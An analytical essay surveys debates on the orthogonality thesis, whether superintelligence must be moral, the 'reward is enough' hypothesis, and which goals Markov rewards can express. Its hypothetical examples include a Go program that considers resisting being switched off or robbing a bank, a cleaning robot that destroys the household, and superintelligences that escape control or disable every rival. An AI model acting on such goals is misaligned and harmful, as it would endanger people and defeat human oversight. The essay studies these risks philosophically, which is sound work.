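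The post gives several reasons why intelligence and goals might be correlated. The simplest is that nearly all developers want their machines to have goals compatible with human life. If such goals are about as easy to produce as any others, most very intelligent machines will have them. This correlation would be strong, but Bostrom's thesis would still be true.

### Happiness in jars

Many people first react to the thesis by thinking that a superintelligence would surely see that a stupid goal is stupid. The AI researcher Richard Loosemore turned this reaction into an argument in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014), which attacks stories where a superintelligent machine does something idiotic with great competence. In one, a machine built to maximise human happiness finds it easier to rewire people's brains so that they are happiest sitting quietly in jars than to build a good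 world for them. Loosemore says that if a person seriously proposed this, "most of us would question that person's sanity". He finds it odd to call a machine that proposes the same thing superintelligent.

Suppose the programmers tell the machine that they did not mean jars and that its reasoning must have gone wrong. The machine knows this can happen, because many of its concepts are vague, some of its probabilities are mistaken, and it has to cut its searches short to save time. If it goes ahead anyway, it is treating this conclusion as beyond doubt while knowing that its conclusions can be wrong. Loosemore calls this the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility" and thinks no coherent system could tolerate the contradiction. He expects a machine with this flaw to notice it and redesign itself to take much more context into account.

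Whether this works depends on the machine's final goal. Suppose first that the nanny wants to do whatever its programmers meant by "make people happy", and has wrongly concluded that they meant jars. The programmers' protest is about the best evidence it could get of what they meant, so ignoring them would be stupid by its own standard. Loosemore is right about this nanny. A machine clever enough to overpower humanity ought to be able to work out what people mean by happiness. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) similarly warns against assuming, without argument, that a superintelligence would have only a primitive understanding of morality or human instructions.

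A nanny could instead have the brain state itself as its final goal, meaning as much activity as possible in people's pleasure circuits. Its programmers might have specified that goal by mistake, or training might have happened to produce it. This nanny understands the protest and agrees that its programmers made an error and wanted something else. It never believed that they wanted jars, so it has no belief to correct. It can be as humble about its reasoning as Loosemore could wish, but it would apply that humility to checking the jars for faults. Loosemore says that these stories make sense only if the machine answers the protest with "I don't care". He takes that answer to be a refusal to consider evidence, but this nanny would be accurately reporting what it wants.

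His argument therefore applies to a misread instruction, not to an odd final goal. His remark about sanity applies more widely, since most people would call the second nanny insane too. They would be using the content test, because a life spent in a jar is worth so little. But the argument about infallibility depends on a contradiction, so it applies only to agents that fail the coherence test, and the second nanny can pass that test.

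Real machines may not fit neatly into either category. Like the kitchen robot, a system trained on examples of happy people might not have a settled goal. Its goal could be either what its trainers meant or the brain state, and a protest might then help settle it in the trainers' favour. Loosemore recommends designs that weigh many weak constraints together, as he thinks people do, so that no single statement of a goal can override all the others. That is a sensible reason to build machines his way, but it doesn't show that the second nanny is impossible.

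Loosemore also accuses Legg and Hutter of replacing the ordinary meaning of "intelligence" with one that lets such a machine qualify. *Architectural Wisdom* (2026) accepts the narrow meaning, using "intelligence" for pursuing a goal and "wisdom" for questioning whether the goal deserves to be pursued. In those terms the second nanny is intelligent but unwise. Neither vocabulary changes what the nanny would do. The choice of meaning matters more in an argument with several premises, because the meaning might change from one premise to the next.

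### Two meanings in one argument

Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon think this has happened in the standard argument for existential risk, the risk that AI will wipe out humanity. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021), they reconstruct the argument from two premises. The first, which they call the singularity claim, is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is the orthogonality thesis. If a machine could have any goal and nobody could control it, its goal might be one that leads to human extinction.

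They accept both premises, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. The singularity claim is about general intelligence, the kind humans have, at a higher level. Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds people's performance "in virtually all domains of interest". The orthogonality thesis is about instrumental intelligence, which is only skill at finding means to an end. Because the two premises use "intelligence" in different senses, the conclusion doesn't follow from them.

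Müller and Cannon try to repair the argument by using a single meaning of "intelligence" throughout, but find that either meaning makes one of the premises doubtful.

| Meaning of "intelligence" | Superintelligent AI would escape human control | Any level of intelligence can go with any goal |
|---|---|---|
| General | Plausible | Doubtful, because the agent could reflect on its goals |
| Instrumental only | Doubtful, because the agent would not look beyond its task | Plausible |

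An example of general intelligence is an adult who, while playing chess with a small child, may decide that the point is for both of them to have fun, and let the child win. She may also leave the game to deal with something more important. Müller and Cannon think that even someone brought up to count grains of sand could reflect on that goal and revise it. If people can do this, an agent that outdoes them in almost every domain should be able to do it too.

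Müller and Cannon then consider instrumental intelligence. AlphaZero plays Go far better than any person but is not dangerous, because it considers only the board. A dangerous Go program would have to consider more than the board. It might realise that it cannot win if someone switches it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent to lose. Müller and Cannon ask why a program that could think of robbing a bank could not also think that winning by better play is more honourable, or that some things matter more than Go. Any line between the thoughts it can and cannot have seems arbitrary to them.

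They consider two further assumptions that might rescue the argument. One is that no goal is better than any other, so reflection could not reveal a better one. The other is that a machine might realise its goal was wrong but have no motive to change it. They think anyone who relies on either assumption to warn of existential risk would have to argue for it. They also think a powerful system with only instrumental intelligence could still do a great deal of damage, so they do not conclude that AI is safe.

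### Judging a goal by the same goal

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström replied within months in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021). He agrees that a superintelligence could reflect on its final goal, because otherwise people would surpass it in at least one domain, but he denies that reflection would usually change the goal.

A machine that wants as many paperclips as possible might wonder whether it would do better to protect ecosystems. It would still judge "better" by the number of paperclips, so it would endorse its existing goal, except in a few odd cases involving threats or bargains. A pebble collector that thinks only about pebbles would endorse its goal too, but the paperclip machine does so after reflecting on its goal, as general intelligence requires.

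Häggström also answers the charge that the line between thoughts is arbitrary. Saying that an agent can have a thought may mean that the agent can consider the thought or that it can come to accept it. A superintelligence can consider the idea that the moon is made of green cheese but is too intelligent to accept it. The Go program can likewise consider the idea that killing everyone would be bad even if it didn't reduce the program's wins. If "bad" means "leads to fewer wins", the idea is false, and the program rejects it. If "bad" means "causes more suffering", the program can accept the idea and remain unmoved, because it wants to win at Go and doesn't care about suffering.

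The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why the paperclip machine could not come to recognise that ecosystems matter more than paperclips. Häggström answered that a machine that could do this would never have had paperclips as its final goal. Its goal would have been something like making paperclips until it found something worthier to do. He admits that this is partly circular, because it assumes that a stable final goal of the simpler kind is possible.

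The reply works best for an agent with a single, precise goal. The adult who lets the child win is weighing several goals against one another, like the people Kolnai described. Häggström suggests that people's flexibility about their goals may be a sign that they are confused about what they want, whereas the machine has a clear goal. That inference seems hasty, because someone can care about both chess and children without being confused about either. His argument does not show that powerful machines will be more like the paperclip maximiser than like this adult. But the orthogonality thesis requires only that a powerful machine could be like the maximiser, and Müller and Cannon have not shown that this is impossible. "Intelligence" can then have the same meaning in both premises. The size of the risk still depends on how likely people are to build such a machine.

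### Whether a superintelligence must be moral

Häggström accepts that his reply would fail if three disputed claims were all true: objective moral truths exist, a sufficiently intelligent agent could learn them, and knowing them would make the agent act on them. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He is sceptical of it but cannot rule it out. Even if all three were true, humanity might not be safe, since the true morality might favour replacing people with something that experiences more pleasure.

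Leonard Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024) examines the Tall Order more closely, but first considers a simpler argument, that because clever people seem on the whole to be better at moral thinking, a superintelligence should be better still. This argument has some merit. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has observed that very few of the twentieth century's great scientists supported the Nazis. The philosopher Peter Railton suggests that learning to respond to a situation's morally important features and learning to respond to its other features may depend on each other. If so, it might be hard to remove moral sensitivity from an intelligent system without damaging the rest of its thinking.

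Dung replies that this is about moral understanding, whereas the orthogonality thesis is about final goals. A machine might write the best ethics papers in the world and still want only paperclips. In Dung's summary of the article, a footballer who wants his team to win has a reason to keep wanting that, since he might otherwise join the other side. The paperclip machine has the same sort of reason to keep its goal, however well it understands the case for changing it.

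Each part of the Tall Order has many supporters. In a 2020 survey, 65 per cent of the philosophers who specialise in the nature of morality accepted or leaned towards moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths. For moral internalism, the view that sincerely judging that one ought to do something necessarily brings a motive to do it, the figure was 41 per cent. Multiplying these figures would overstate how many accept both, because realists are more likely than others to reject internalism. Many internalists also hold a weaker version of the view. Some think the motive is guaranteed only in people who are psychologically normal, or rational in practical matters, and some think other motives can override it. On these weaker versions, a superintelligence could judge that it ought to do something and still not do it, either because its psychology is abnormal or because it has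 a stronger desire, such as to make paperclips.

Dung then grants the strongest version of internalism and argues that it still doesn't help. Strong internalists usually accept that a professor of ethics could give excellent moral advice and feel no inclination to follow it. They say that when he tells his students he ought to give more to charity, he is not making a genuine moral judgement, because a genuine one would move him. Internalism likewise implies that a machine that declares killing wrong and then turns everybody into paperclips never really judged that killing was wrong, which Dung calls "not comforting".

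A superintelligence would necessarily be moral only if its intelligence led it to genuine moral judgements and the resulting motives were stronger than all its others. Knowing what morality requires, as the professor does, would not be enough. The first condition is harder to defend. Dung says that an opponent of the thesis would have to show that an agent needs particular final goals to have or learn certain problem-solving abilities. Here, that would mean showing that nothing could predict and plan well in a complicated world without caring about right and wrong.

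*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues for a dependence of roughly this kind. Perception, learning and reasoning evolved, and what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. Evolved intelligence is therefore "inherently value-laden", and the paper calls the paperclip scenario highly unrealistic because it assumes that intelligence and values are completely separate. This is plausible for animals, but a machine need not acquire its abilities in the same way. The need to survive and flourish, which wolves share, also leaves plenty of room for bad goals. Dung himself leaves open whether just any reward could train a system to handle a wide range of real-world tasks. If not, general ability would limit a system's possible goals, but not necessarily to moral ones.

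### Values that move with beliefs

Jessica Taylor, an AI researcher, holds that intelligence and goals are neither independent nor bound to converge. She calls this the obliqueness thesis, after a line that is neither parallel nor at right angles to another. In her view, an agent does not divide neatly into beliefs that improve as it gets cleverer and values that stay separate from them. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026), an essay by the pseudonymous writer lumpenspace, adopts the thesis as a starting point.

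Goals depend on beliefs partly because an agent has to express a goal in terms of what it thinks the world contains, and learning changes that. Suppose the pebble collector starts by wanting small round stones. Then it studies geology and finds no sharp boundary between pebbles and gravel. It learns to make perfect glass pebbles, and later to simulate a whole beach in detail. It now has to decide which of these count as pebbles, and its original goal may not settle the question. Two identical collectors might decide differently, and a less intelligent machine would never face the choice. So the goal a clever collector ends up with depends partly on how much it has learned.

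A similar thing happens to agents with circular preferences, like Ann's about the paintings. As these agents get better at planning, they are more likely to notice the circle and change one of their preferences to break it. Becoming more intelligent has then changed what they want, even if they could have changed a different preference instead.

This does not refute Bostrom's claim about possibility, since a highly intelligent collector of some kind of pebble could still exist. It counts against a stronger form of the thesis, which holds that building a superintelligence with a bizarre goal is no harder than pursuing the goal itself. It also complicates Häggström's reply. An agent can use its current goal to judge a change to that goal only if the goal is specific enough, and a pebble collector's goal may not determine whether glass beads count. But such changes have no particular tendency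 to make a goal saner, since a collector that decides to include glass beads still spends its life collecting small round objects.

### Which goals survive

Lumpenspace goes further than Taylor and claims that the changes have a direction. In the essay, Lumpenspace accepts that a superintelligent paperclip maximiser is possible and that intelligence doesn't bring human morality with it. But Lumpenspace argues that among agents that arise, improve themselves and compete with one another, goals that favour greater intelligence and keeping more options open have a "systematic Darwinian advantage" over goals like making paperclips.

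One reason is that a narrow goal takes work to maintain. The paperclip maximiser has to keep working out what counts as a paperclip as its picture of the world changes. It must also refuse any self-improvement that would weaken its devotion, and hold off rivals that don't have these burdens. The essay also takes from the philosopher Nick Land the idea that means turn into ends under selection. It offers human beings as weak evidence. Evolution made people like status and exploring the next valley, and they now build rockets and study abstract mathematics.

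One objection is that a paperclip maximiser could pursue science and power as means, and so compete just as well. The essay replies that selection also favours goals that hold up while the agent is changing itself, and that an agent which values intelligence for its own sake has less to protect. That may be true, but nobody has measured how much protecting a goal would hold an agent back, and the effect might be tiny. One reader pointed out that ants do very well without much intelligence, and that swarms of simple agents that copy themselves quickly might beat a few clever ones. Lumpenspace answered that ants are not competing to control the future, and that people could wipe them out if they were.

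Lumpenspace takes another objection more seriously. A machine with a stupid goal might need to win only once. If it got far enough ahead to disable every rival, selection between agents would stop and the goal might last indefinitely. Lumpenspace replies that keeping that much power would itself demand constant intelligence, because the winner would have to watch for new threats and police its own copies. This reply seems to miss the point, because a machine can use intelligence constantly and still use it all for paperclips. Lumpenspace does name some results that would count against the whole view, such as very capable models keeping the literal targets of their training even as their understanding of the world changes, or agents with rigid, narrow goals regularly beating agents that seek intelligence.

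If the argument is right, it bears on how likely various goals are, which Bostrom's thesis left open, but not on whether they are sane. Suppose two groups of machines start with equal resources. One puts all of them into growth and grows by 10 per cent a year. The other spends some on collecting pebbles and grows by 8 per cent. After a century the first group has more than six times as much as the second. It is the better competitor, but growing only to grow further may be no more worthwhile than collecting pebbles. If the second group had spent the same share of its resources on caring for the sick, it would have fallen behind just as fast.

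## The hypothesis that reward is enough, 2021–2022

In 2021 David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton, who all worked at DeepMind, asked which goals would make an agent intelligent, nearly the reverse of Bostrom's question about what goals an intelligent agent could have. They answered that almost any goal would, as long as the agent had to pursue it in a complicated enough world.

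AI researchers had usually given each ability its own objective. They trained vision systems to label photographs and language systems to parse sentences, and they studied social skill by looking for equilibria, sets of strategies in which no player can gain by being the only one to change. Silver and colleagues proposed maximising reward as a single objective that would explain all these abilities.

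### The squirrel and the kitchen robot

Their first example is a squirrel that is rewarded for avoiding hunger. To stay fed, it has to recognise good nuts, handle them, choose where to bury them and remember where they are. It also has to mislead other squirrels that might steal the nuts.

Silver and colleagues argue that in a rich environment, no agent can get the most reward available without perception, memory, planning and many other abilities. The single objective of maximising reward can therefore be enough to produce them all, even if nobody sets the agent a separate task for each. Language helps an agent get reward because understanding a shouted warning lets it avoid harm, and bargaining gets it more food. They apply the same argument to general intelligence. Legg and Hutter had measured general intelligence over infinitely many environments, but Silver and colleagues think a single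 environment would be enough if it was as varied as the natural world, where an animal has to forage, fight and flee to stay alive.

"Reward is enough" argues that reward maximisation explains more about abilities than a separate objective for each one does. A system trained to tell crocodiles from logs can do so because someone chose the task, whereas an animal can because crocodiles eat animals. The animal's reward also determines how much a mistake matters, since taking a crocodile for a log is worse for a swimmer than for a walker.

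Social skill is similar. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium strategy is to play each move a third of the time, which breaks even on average. Against someone who plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, always playing paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter. A reward-maximiser would learn to exploit this opponent, while an agent built to play the equilibrium would not.

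The argument is valid, but only for an agent that gets the most reward possible. Suppose bluffing saves a squirrel three nuts in every hundred. A squirrel that never bluffs still gets 97 per cent of the food that the best squirrel gets, and it may live a long life without learning to bluff. Silver and colleagues allow for agents with limited memory and time, and require only that a good agent perform well. Such an agent could lack any ability that adds little to its reward.

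Their second example is a kitchen robot whose reward is cleanliness. They say it must learn to recognise dirty utensils, follow conversation for hints of future mess, and encourage small children to be tidier. Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, replies that the robot could keep the kitchen clean without learning any of this, by destroying everything that makes a mess, including the pets, the children and their parents. To prevent this, someone has to give the robot constraints in advance, and Glukhov concludes that its success then depends partly on human intelligence.

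This is a serious objection to building such a robot but a weaker one to the hypothesis, because a robot that could dispose of a whole household would need plenty of perception and planning. But it would no longer need to coax toddlers or follow conversation. The abilities needed to maximise a reward therefore depend on the available shortcuts, and a rich environment may contain many shortcuts as well as difficulties.

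### What AlphaZero learned from winning

Silver and colleagues' best evidence in 2021 came from the board game Go. Programmers had worked separately on openings, tactics, endgames and the shapes stones make, and had found it very hard to combine the results. AlphaZero was rewarded only for the outcome of the game. It discovered new openings, used shapes that surprised experts, and learned to play safe when ahead. It also learned to balance territory, the area a player has more or less secured, against influence over the rest of the board. In chess, the same method produced different skills, such as keeping the king safe.

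Herbert Roitblat, a cognitive scientist, argues in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) that AlphaZero's designers had already done much of the work. They gave it the rules, a method for searching possible moves, and itself as an opponent. It always took a board position as input and produced a set of move probabilities. It never had to discover that it was playing a game or which actions were allowed.

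Roitblat is right that AlphaZero did not get its intelligence from reward alone. But nobody programmed it with openings or the concept of influence, so it shows that one reward can replace several specialised objectives once people have supplied the framework. It is much weaker evidence about perception or language, which Go doesn't require. Silver and colleagues acknowledge that such examples are far narrower than the environments animals face.

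Roitblat also interprets *Reward is enough* as claiming that learning starts from a blank slate. Some of the same researchers had said this about AlphaZero in an earlier paper, but *Reward is enough* allows for innate knowledge. Its example is a new-born gazelle, which may have to run from a lion before it has had a chance to learn about lions.

### Why pebbles would do

Silver and colleagues use the pebble collector as a counterexample to the common view that only a carefully designed reward could lead to general intelligence. Its reward is very simple, yet pursuing it takes a wide range of skills. They make the same point about the squirrel, which would have to see, move and handle things whether its reward were surviving, avoiding pain or having offspring. They conclude that whether a reward produces intelligence is often "orthogonal" to what the reward is for.

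Bostrom had used "orthogonal" to mean that an agent's intelligence does not settle its goals. Silver and colleagues use it to mean that an agent's goal has little effect on how intelligent it becomes. If they are right, an agent could become as intelligent by collecting pebbles as by curing patients, and nobody could infer from the collector's knowledge of tides and markets that it was using this knowledge for anything worthwhile. Silver and colleagues never say that pebbles are worth collecting, and their hypothesis doesn't require it. The hypothesis also gives no support to the hope that intelligence will bring sane goals with it.

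However, a goal has to be demanding. The collector can always use another lorry because each extra pebble earns another point. If it earned points only for its first ten pebbles, it could pick them up on the nearest beach and stop. If it earned a point at every step whatever it did, it would not need to learn anything. Most people would think it saner to collect ten pebbles for a flowerpot than to collect pebbles without end, but only the endless goal calls for much intelligence.

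### Whether trial and error would get there

All this concerns what a successful agent would be like, not how to build one. Silver and colleagues separately conjecture that powerful agents learning by trial and error in rich environments will develop these abilities in practice. They do not guarantee how much experience this would take, and they accept that one could construct environments in which such learning fails.

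One difficulty is that a reward carries so little information. After a long game of chess, a program learns only whether it won, lost or drew. The usual remedy is a value function, the agent's own estimate of the return still to come. AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021) is a conversation in which Sutton explains the idea to the psychologist Stephen Hanson as an intuitive sense of how well one is doing. If $V(s)$ is the estimate in state $s$, the agent learns from the temporal-difference error:

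$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

Suppose a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, with no discounting ($\gamma = 1$). The program estimates the value of its position at 0.1. Its opponent then leaves a queen undefended, and the estimate rises to 0.7. No reward has arrived, but the error is $0 + 0.7 - 0.1 = 0.6$, so the program can already raise its estimate of the earlier position and become more likely to make the moves that led there. Sutton thinks dopamine signals this kind of error in the brain. Similarly, a scientist who hears that she has won a grant feels good before the money has made her life easier.

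A value function helps an agent learn from rare rewards, but the agent still has to try a good action before it can learn that the action is good. Roitblat says that reward only selects among behaviours that are already available. A mouse in a dark cave will not learn to fly and navigate by sonar, however much that would help it. Silver and colleagues could reply that they never claimed any particular agent would gain such abilities. But that reply makes the agent's capacities an essential part of the explanation, along with the reward and the environment.

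Glukhov thinks that trial and error can improve things but not invent them, and his example is error correction. One way to send four bits over a noisy line is to send each bit three times and take the majority, which uses twelve bits. Glukhov accepts that evolution could find a scheme like this by adding copies for as long as they helped. A cleverer code adds just three check bits, each depending on several of the original four, and can correct any single error using seven bits in total. He doesn't believe that an agent trained on a single reward could invent that code. But people invented it, and under the hypothesis he is attacking, people are themselves reward-maximisers, so the example counts against the hypothesis only if we already agree that they are not.

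Hanson also pressed Sutton on the paper's very brief treatment of the internal models that agents need in order to plan. Sutton answered that the paper could not discuss them because it was about the problem, not the methods for solving it. "Reward is enough for the problem, in my eyes, not for the solution," he said. This claim is much more modest than the paper's title. Lecture slides from McGill University based on Silver and colleagues describe the paper as a thought experiment and suggest that "Interaction + Goals are enough" might be a better title.

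### Why prediction and imitation fall short

Silver and colleagues also consider whether something other than reward could be enough, such as learning to predict what an agent will observe next. They think prediction would help the agent understand its experience but would not give it a basis for choosing what to do. Someone with a perfect weather forecast may know that it will rain at four o'clock, but she has no reason to take an umbrella unless she minds getting wet.

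An agent can choose actions by imitating what a person would do in its place. Silver and colleagues object that an imitator is limited mostly to behaviour that people already exhibit. In their example, a huge collection of recordings of squirrels gathering nuts would be unlikely to show anyone how to build a nut-harvesting machine. An imitator might generalise from its data, but they expect it to do so imperfectly. An agent that acts for itself can find and correct errors in its knowledge. They also doubt that copying people would prepare an agent for goals and environments unlike any that people have.

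Their argument about prediction seems right, though it shows only that prediction needs something added to it. Their argument about imitation depends on how far an imitator can generalise, an empirical question that later language models tested much more severely than anything available in 2021. They accept that both prediction and imitation can be useful, since a reward-maximiser may predict its observations and watch other agents to get more reward later.

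### Rats that learned without food

A famous experiment on rats appears to show learning without reward. In 1930 the psychologists Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik put hungry rats through a maze full of dead ends, with swinging doors and curtains that hid what lay beyond each junction. Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze* says that each rat had one run a day. Some rats always found food at the end, some never did, and the rest found none until the eleventh day. UCF Pressbooks' *Psych in Real Life* gives the approximate average number of wrong turns.

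| Group | Run 1 | Run 11 | Run 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food on every run | 30 | 8 | 5 |
| Food from run 11 | 30 | 16 | 5 |
| No food | 30 | 16 | 16 |

The rats in the middle row did not know about the food until they reached the end of run 11, so run 12 was their first chance to act on it. After one meal they did as well as rats that had found food every day, and according to a textbook extract from Nova Southeastern University, they went on to do better. Tolman concluded that they had learned the layout during the first ten days but had no reason to use it.

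The experiment doesn't quite prove that the rats had learned without reward. Jensen (2006), in *Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps*, reviewed 48 introductory psychology textbooks and listed that conclusion among their persistent errors. Even the rats that never found food went from 30 wrong turns to 16, so they may have been getting some other reward, such as being let out of the maze. Tolman's idea that rats carry a map in their heads has had mixed support. *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on* (2026), a meta-analysis of a later experiment in which rats had to find a short cut, reports that the result replicates poorly.

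If the rats did learn the maze with no reward at all, that would refute the view that animals learn only what earns them a reward at the time. Silver and colleagues do not hold that view. An agent may learn how its world works because the knowledge will probably bring it reward later. Sutton told Hanson, "You need a model in order to get a reward."

Menezes, Zeng and Cheng (2026), in *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations*, built a reinforcement learning agent that behaves much like Tolman's rats. It learns two things separately. One is $M(s, s', a)$, roughly how often it expects to visit place $s'$ if it takes action $a$ in place $s$, with later visits counting for less. The other is $R(s')$, the reward in each place. It values an action by combining them:

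$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{s'} M(s,s',a)\,R(s')$$

Suppose the agent has learned that, from a given junction, it can expect 0.8 discounted visits to the final box if it turns left and 0.2 if it turns right. While the box is empty, both turns are worth nothing. When a reward of 5 appears in the box, left becomes worth 4 and right becomes worth 1, and the agent does not have to learn the maze again. In the simulations, once the goal brought a reward, agents that had explored for 50 unrewarded trials reached it faster than agents that had not explored.

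This shows that latent learning is compatible with maximising reward, but not that reward produced it, because the programmers built the agent to learn $M$ whether or not it was getting any reward. In real rats, evolution may have done the equivalent, since rats that learned their way around would have eaten better and had more offspring. Silver and colleagues treat reproductive success as one possible reward, and add that an animal may also learn during its life from a separate internal reward that promotes reproductive success. Allowing both kinds of reward makes it harder to say which one a given rat is maximising.

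### Behaviourism and economic man

The behaviourist B. F. Skinner explained what animals and people do by their history of rewards and punishments, and tried to explain language the same way. Glukhov thinks Silver and colleagues have revived the most radical form of Skinner's theory under new names, calling stimuli "states" and responses "actions". They had expected the comparison, and answer that a reinforcement learning agent can construct and use an internal state, such as a memory of where it has been. Glukhov replies that Skinner never denied that animals have internal states. Skinner thought these states were products of an animal's genes and history and explained little by themselves.

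Sutton told Hanson that researchers in his field are not behaviourists because they study what goes on inside the mind. That is true of the field, which designs value functions and models. But "Reward is enough" deliberately describes little of the agent's internal workings and explains its abilities by its reward and environment, much as Skinner did.

The hypothesis's resemblance to Skinner's theory is a problem only if it shares that theory's faults. Roitblat recalls the linguist Noam Chomsky's best-known complaint about the theory. When someone looks at a painting and says "Dutch", Skinner has to assume that something about the painting had earned a reward for that word before. But if the person had said "hideous" or suggested lunch, Skinner could have explained that just as easily by pointing to some other feature of the painting. An explanation that would fit any remark doesn't show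 why the person made this one.

Glukhov finds a similar weakness in economic man, the imaginary person in economics who always seeks the most wealth. He says that neither typical criminals nor typical innovators maximise reward, because the criminals would earn more over their lives from honest work and the innovators get little or nothing for their inventions. This does not follow, because reward need not be money. The criminal may care far more about this week than about next year, and the innovator may love the work. But once such preferences count, as Glukhov says, nobody can tell exactly what the innovator is maximising or check that she does so.

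In the AIhub conversation, Hanson raised the same difficulty with the example of animals that had learned to press a lever for food and kept pressing it, ignoring a full bowl at the back of the cage. Sutton answered that "we don't know what our rewards are", and that people may value understanding the world for its own sake. He still prefers to assume that all of this comes down to a single number, although *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) objects that one number cannot properly represent conflicting aims.

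### What could fail a test

Roitblat's main objection is that the argument is circular. Silver and colleagues treat intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, measure success at goals by reward, and then explain intelligence by reward maximisation. He compares this to a Molière character's explanation that opium makes people sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power.

Sutton comes close to agreeing. He told Hanson that anything with a general computational ability to maximise reward is intelligent "almost by definition". But the hypothesis also covers perception, language and the other abilities, and we can check for those without mentioning reward. For example, we can test whether a robot can tell a clean fork from a dirty one, so the claim that a reward for cleanliness would lead it to learn the difference is not circular.

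The words "can be understood as" make part of the hypothesis a way of describing behaviour that no observation could refute. Silver and colleagues accept that for any behaviour, one can choose a reward that it maximises. If a squirrel sits on a branch all day while its rivals take its nuts, we can say that it is maximising rest. The claim that a reward maximiser must have any ability its environment demands is also true by definition, because an environment "demands" an ability when no agent can get the most reward without it.

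Silver and colleagues say they are making a much stronger claim, that the abilities will arise from pursuing rewards that do not specify them. This could be false. Even in rich environments, ordinary rewards might have simple solutions that do not require the abilities, or the abilities might be useful but too hard to find by trial and error. A failed experiment would prove little unless the experimenters had settled beforehand how powerful the agent and how rich the environment needed to be, because critics could otherwise say afterwards that one or the other was inadequate.

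Researchers could test the hypothesis by simulating a long and varied coast with people living on it, and training copies of one learning program there for the same length of time. One copy would get a point for each pebble it collected, another for each piece of driftwood, and another for each fish. If all of them learned to navigate, plan ahead and trade with the inhabitants, that would be good evidence for the hypothesis. If each one settled into a single narrow routine, that would count against it, at least for that program and that coast.

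## Whether every goal can be written as a reward, 2004–2024

Sutton's reward hypothesis is that every goal can be treated as maximising the expected total of a single number, the reward. Taha dates the hypothesis to 2004 in *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*, a report on a conference session with Sutton. Pebbles, driftwood and fish are easy to count, so a designer could reward a machine for collecting any of them. How to reward a machine for being fair, keeping its word or taking no needless risks is less obvious, but the hypothesis implies that there is always a way.

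To refute the reward-is-enough hypothesis, a critic would need a rich environment in which a reward-maximiser such as the squirrel did well without becoming very intelligent. Refuting Sutton's hypothesis instead takes a goal that no reward can express, whether or not pursuing that goal would teach an agent anything.

Sutton's wording does not specify what a goal is, what a reward may depend on, or when a reward counts as expressing a goal. Theorists have answered these questions differently, so their results can look more contradictory than they are.

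### Two tablecloths

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind, and a learning agent, Bob, who only maximises reward. Alice has to turn her task into a Markov reward, which can depend on Bob's current state and action but not on what he did earlier. She can specify the task by listing the policies she would accept, by ranking policies (perhaps only roughly, as excellent, good or terrible), or by ranking courses of events of a fixed length. For example, she might want Bob to reach a goal safely within thirty steps or, failing that, a halfway point within twenty.

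Abel and colleagues proved that Alice can use each of these ways to specify tasks that no Markov reward can express. The simplest interesting case has two states and two actions. Suppose Bob lays two tables and can put a red or a blue cloth on each. Alice wants the tables to match but doesn't mind which colour he uses. (The original example requires a different action in each state, but the argument is the same.) Let the rewards for red and blue be $a$ and $b$ at the first table, and $c$ and $d$ at the second.

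| First cloth | Second cloth | Return | Acceptable to Alice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Red | $a + \gamma c$ | Yes |
| Blue | Blue | $b + \gamma d$ | Yes |
| Red | Blue | $a + \gamma d$ | No |
| Blue | Red | $b + \gamma c$ | No |

The returns of the two matching policies add up to $a + b + \gamma c + \gamma d$, and so do the returns of the two mismatched ones. Suppose Alice makes both matching policies optimal, with a return of 5 each. The mismatched returns must then also add up to 10, and neither can exceed 5, so both are 5 and Bob has no reason to match the cloths. Letting red tables score higher than blue ones doesn't help. If each matching policy returned more than each mismatched one, the matching pair would have the larger total, but the two totals are always equal.

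The problem arises because Bob's state at the second table doesn't include the colour of the first cloth. If he remembers it, the second table becomes two states, one after red and one after blue. Alice can then give a reward of 1 for red after red, 1 for blue after blue, and 0 for everything else. Both matching policies now return $\gamma$ and both mismatched ones return 0. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) likewise gives a two-state example that Markov rewards can't express but "reward machines", which are rewards with a small built-in memory, can.

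In this example Bob needs to remember only one colour, even if he has ten tables to lay. But if Alice's wishes for the tenth table depended on every earlier cloth, Bob would need 512 states for that table and would have to learn what to do in each. This is one reason Abel and colleagues concentrate on Markov rewards.

Abel and colleagues also checked how common such failures are. They generated random lists of acceptable policies, 200 at a time, mostly for environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the lists had no Markov reward. The share of lists with a Markov reward fell as the acceptable policies became less alike, which fits the restaurant example, where the two acceptable policies differ at every table. The exact shares don't mean much, because random lists are not much like the goals people have. More usefully, they found a fast procedure that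 takes a task and an environment and either produces a suitable reward or reports that none exists.

One of their other counterexamples is less convincing. Suppose the restaurant has a terrace that Bob can never reach, and Alice accepts only policies that would put a blue cloth there. No reward can favour those policies, because they lead to the same events as policies that would put a red cloth there. Bowling and colleagues reply, in effect, that Alice then has no preference about anything that happens. They also doubt that a list of policies is the right way to define a goal. If Alice has already worked out what Bob should do in every situation, he only has to follow instructions, and they think intelligence requires more than that.

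### Five conditions

Bowling and colleagues instead treated a goal as a ranking of histories and of gambles between them, where a history is everything an agent observes and does over some period. They proved that a Markov reward can express such a goal if and only if the ranking meets five conditions. Four are von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions for coherent preferences, and the fifth is about time. Goals that seem reasonable can break any of the five.

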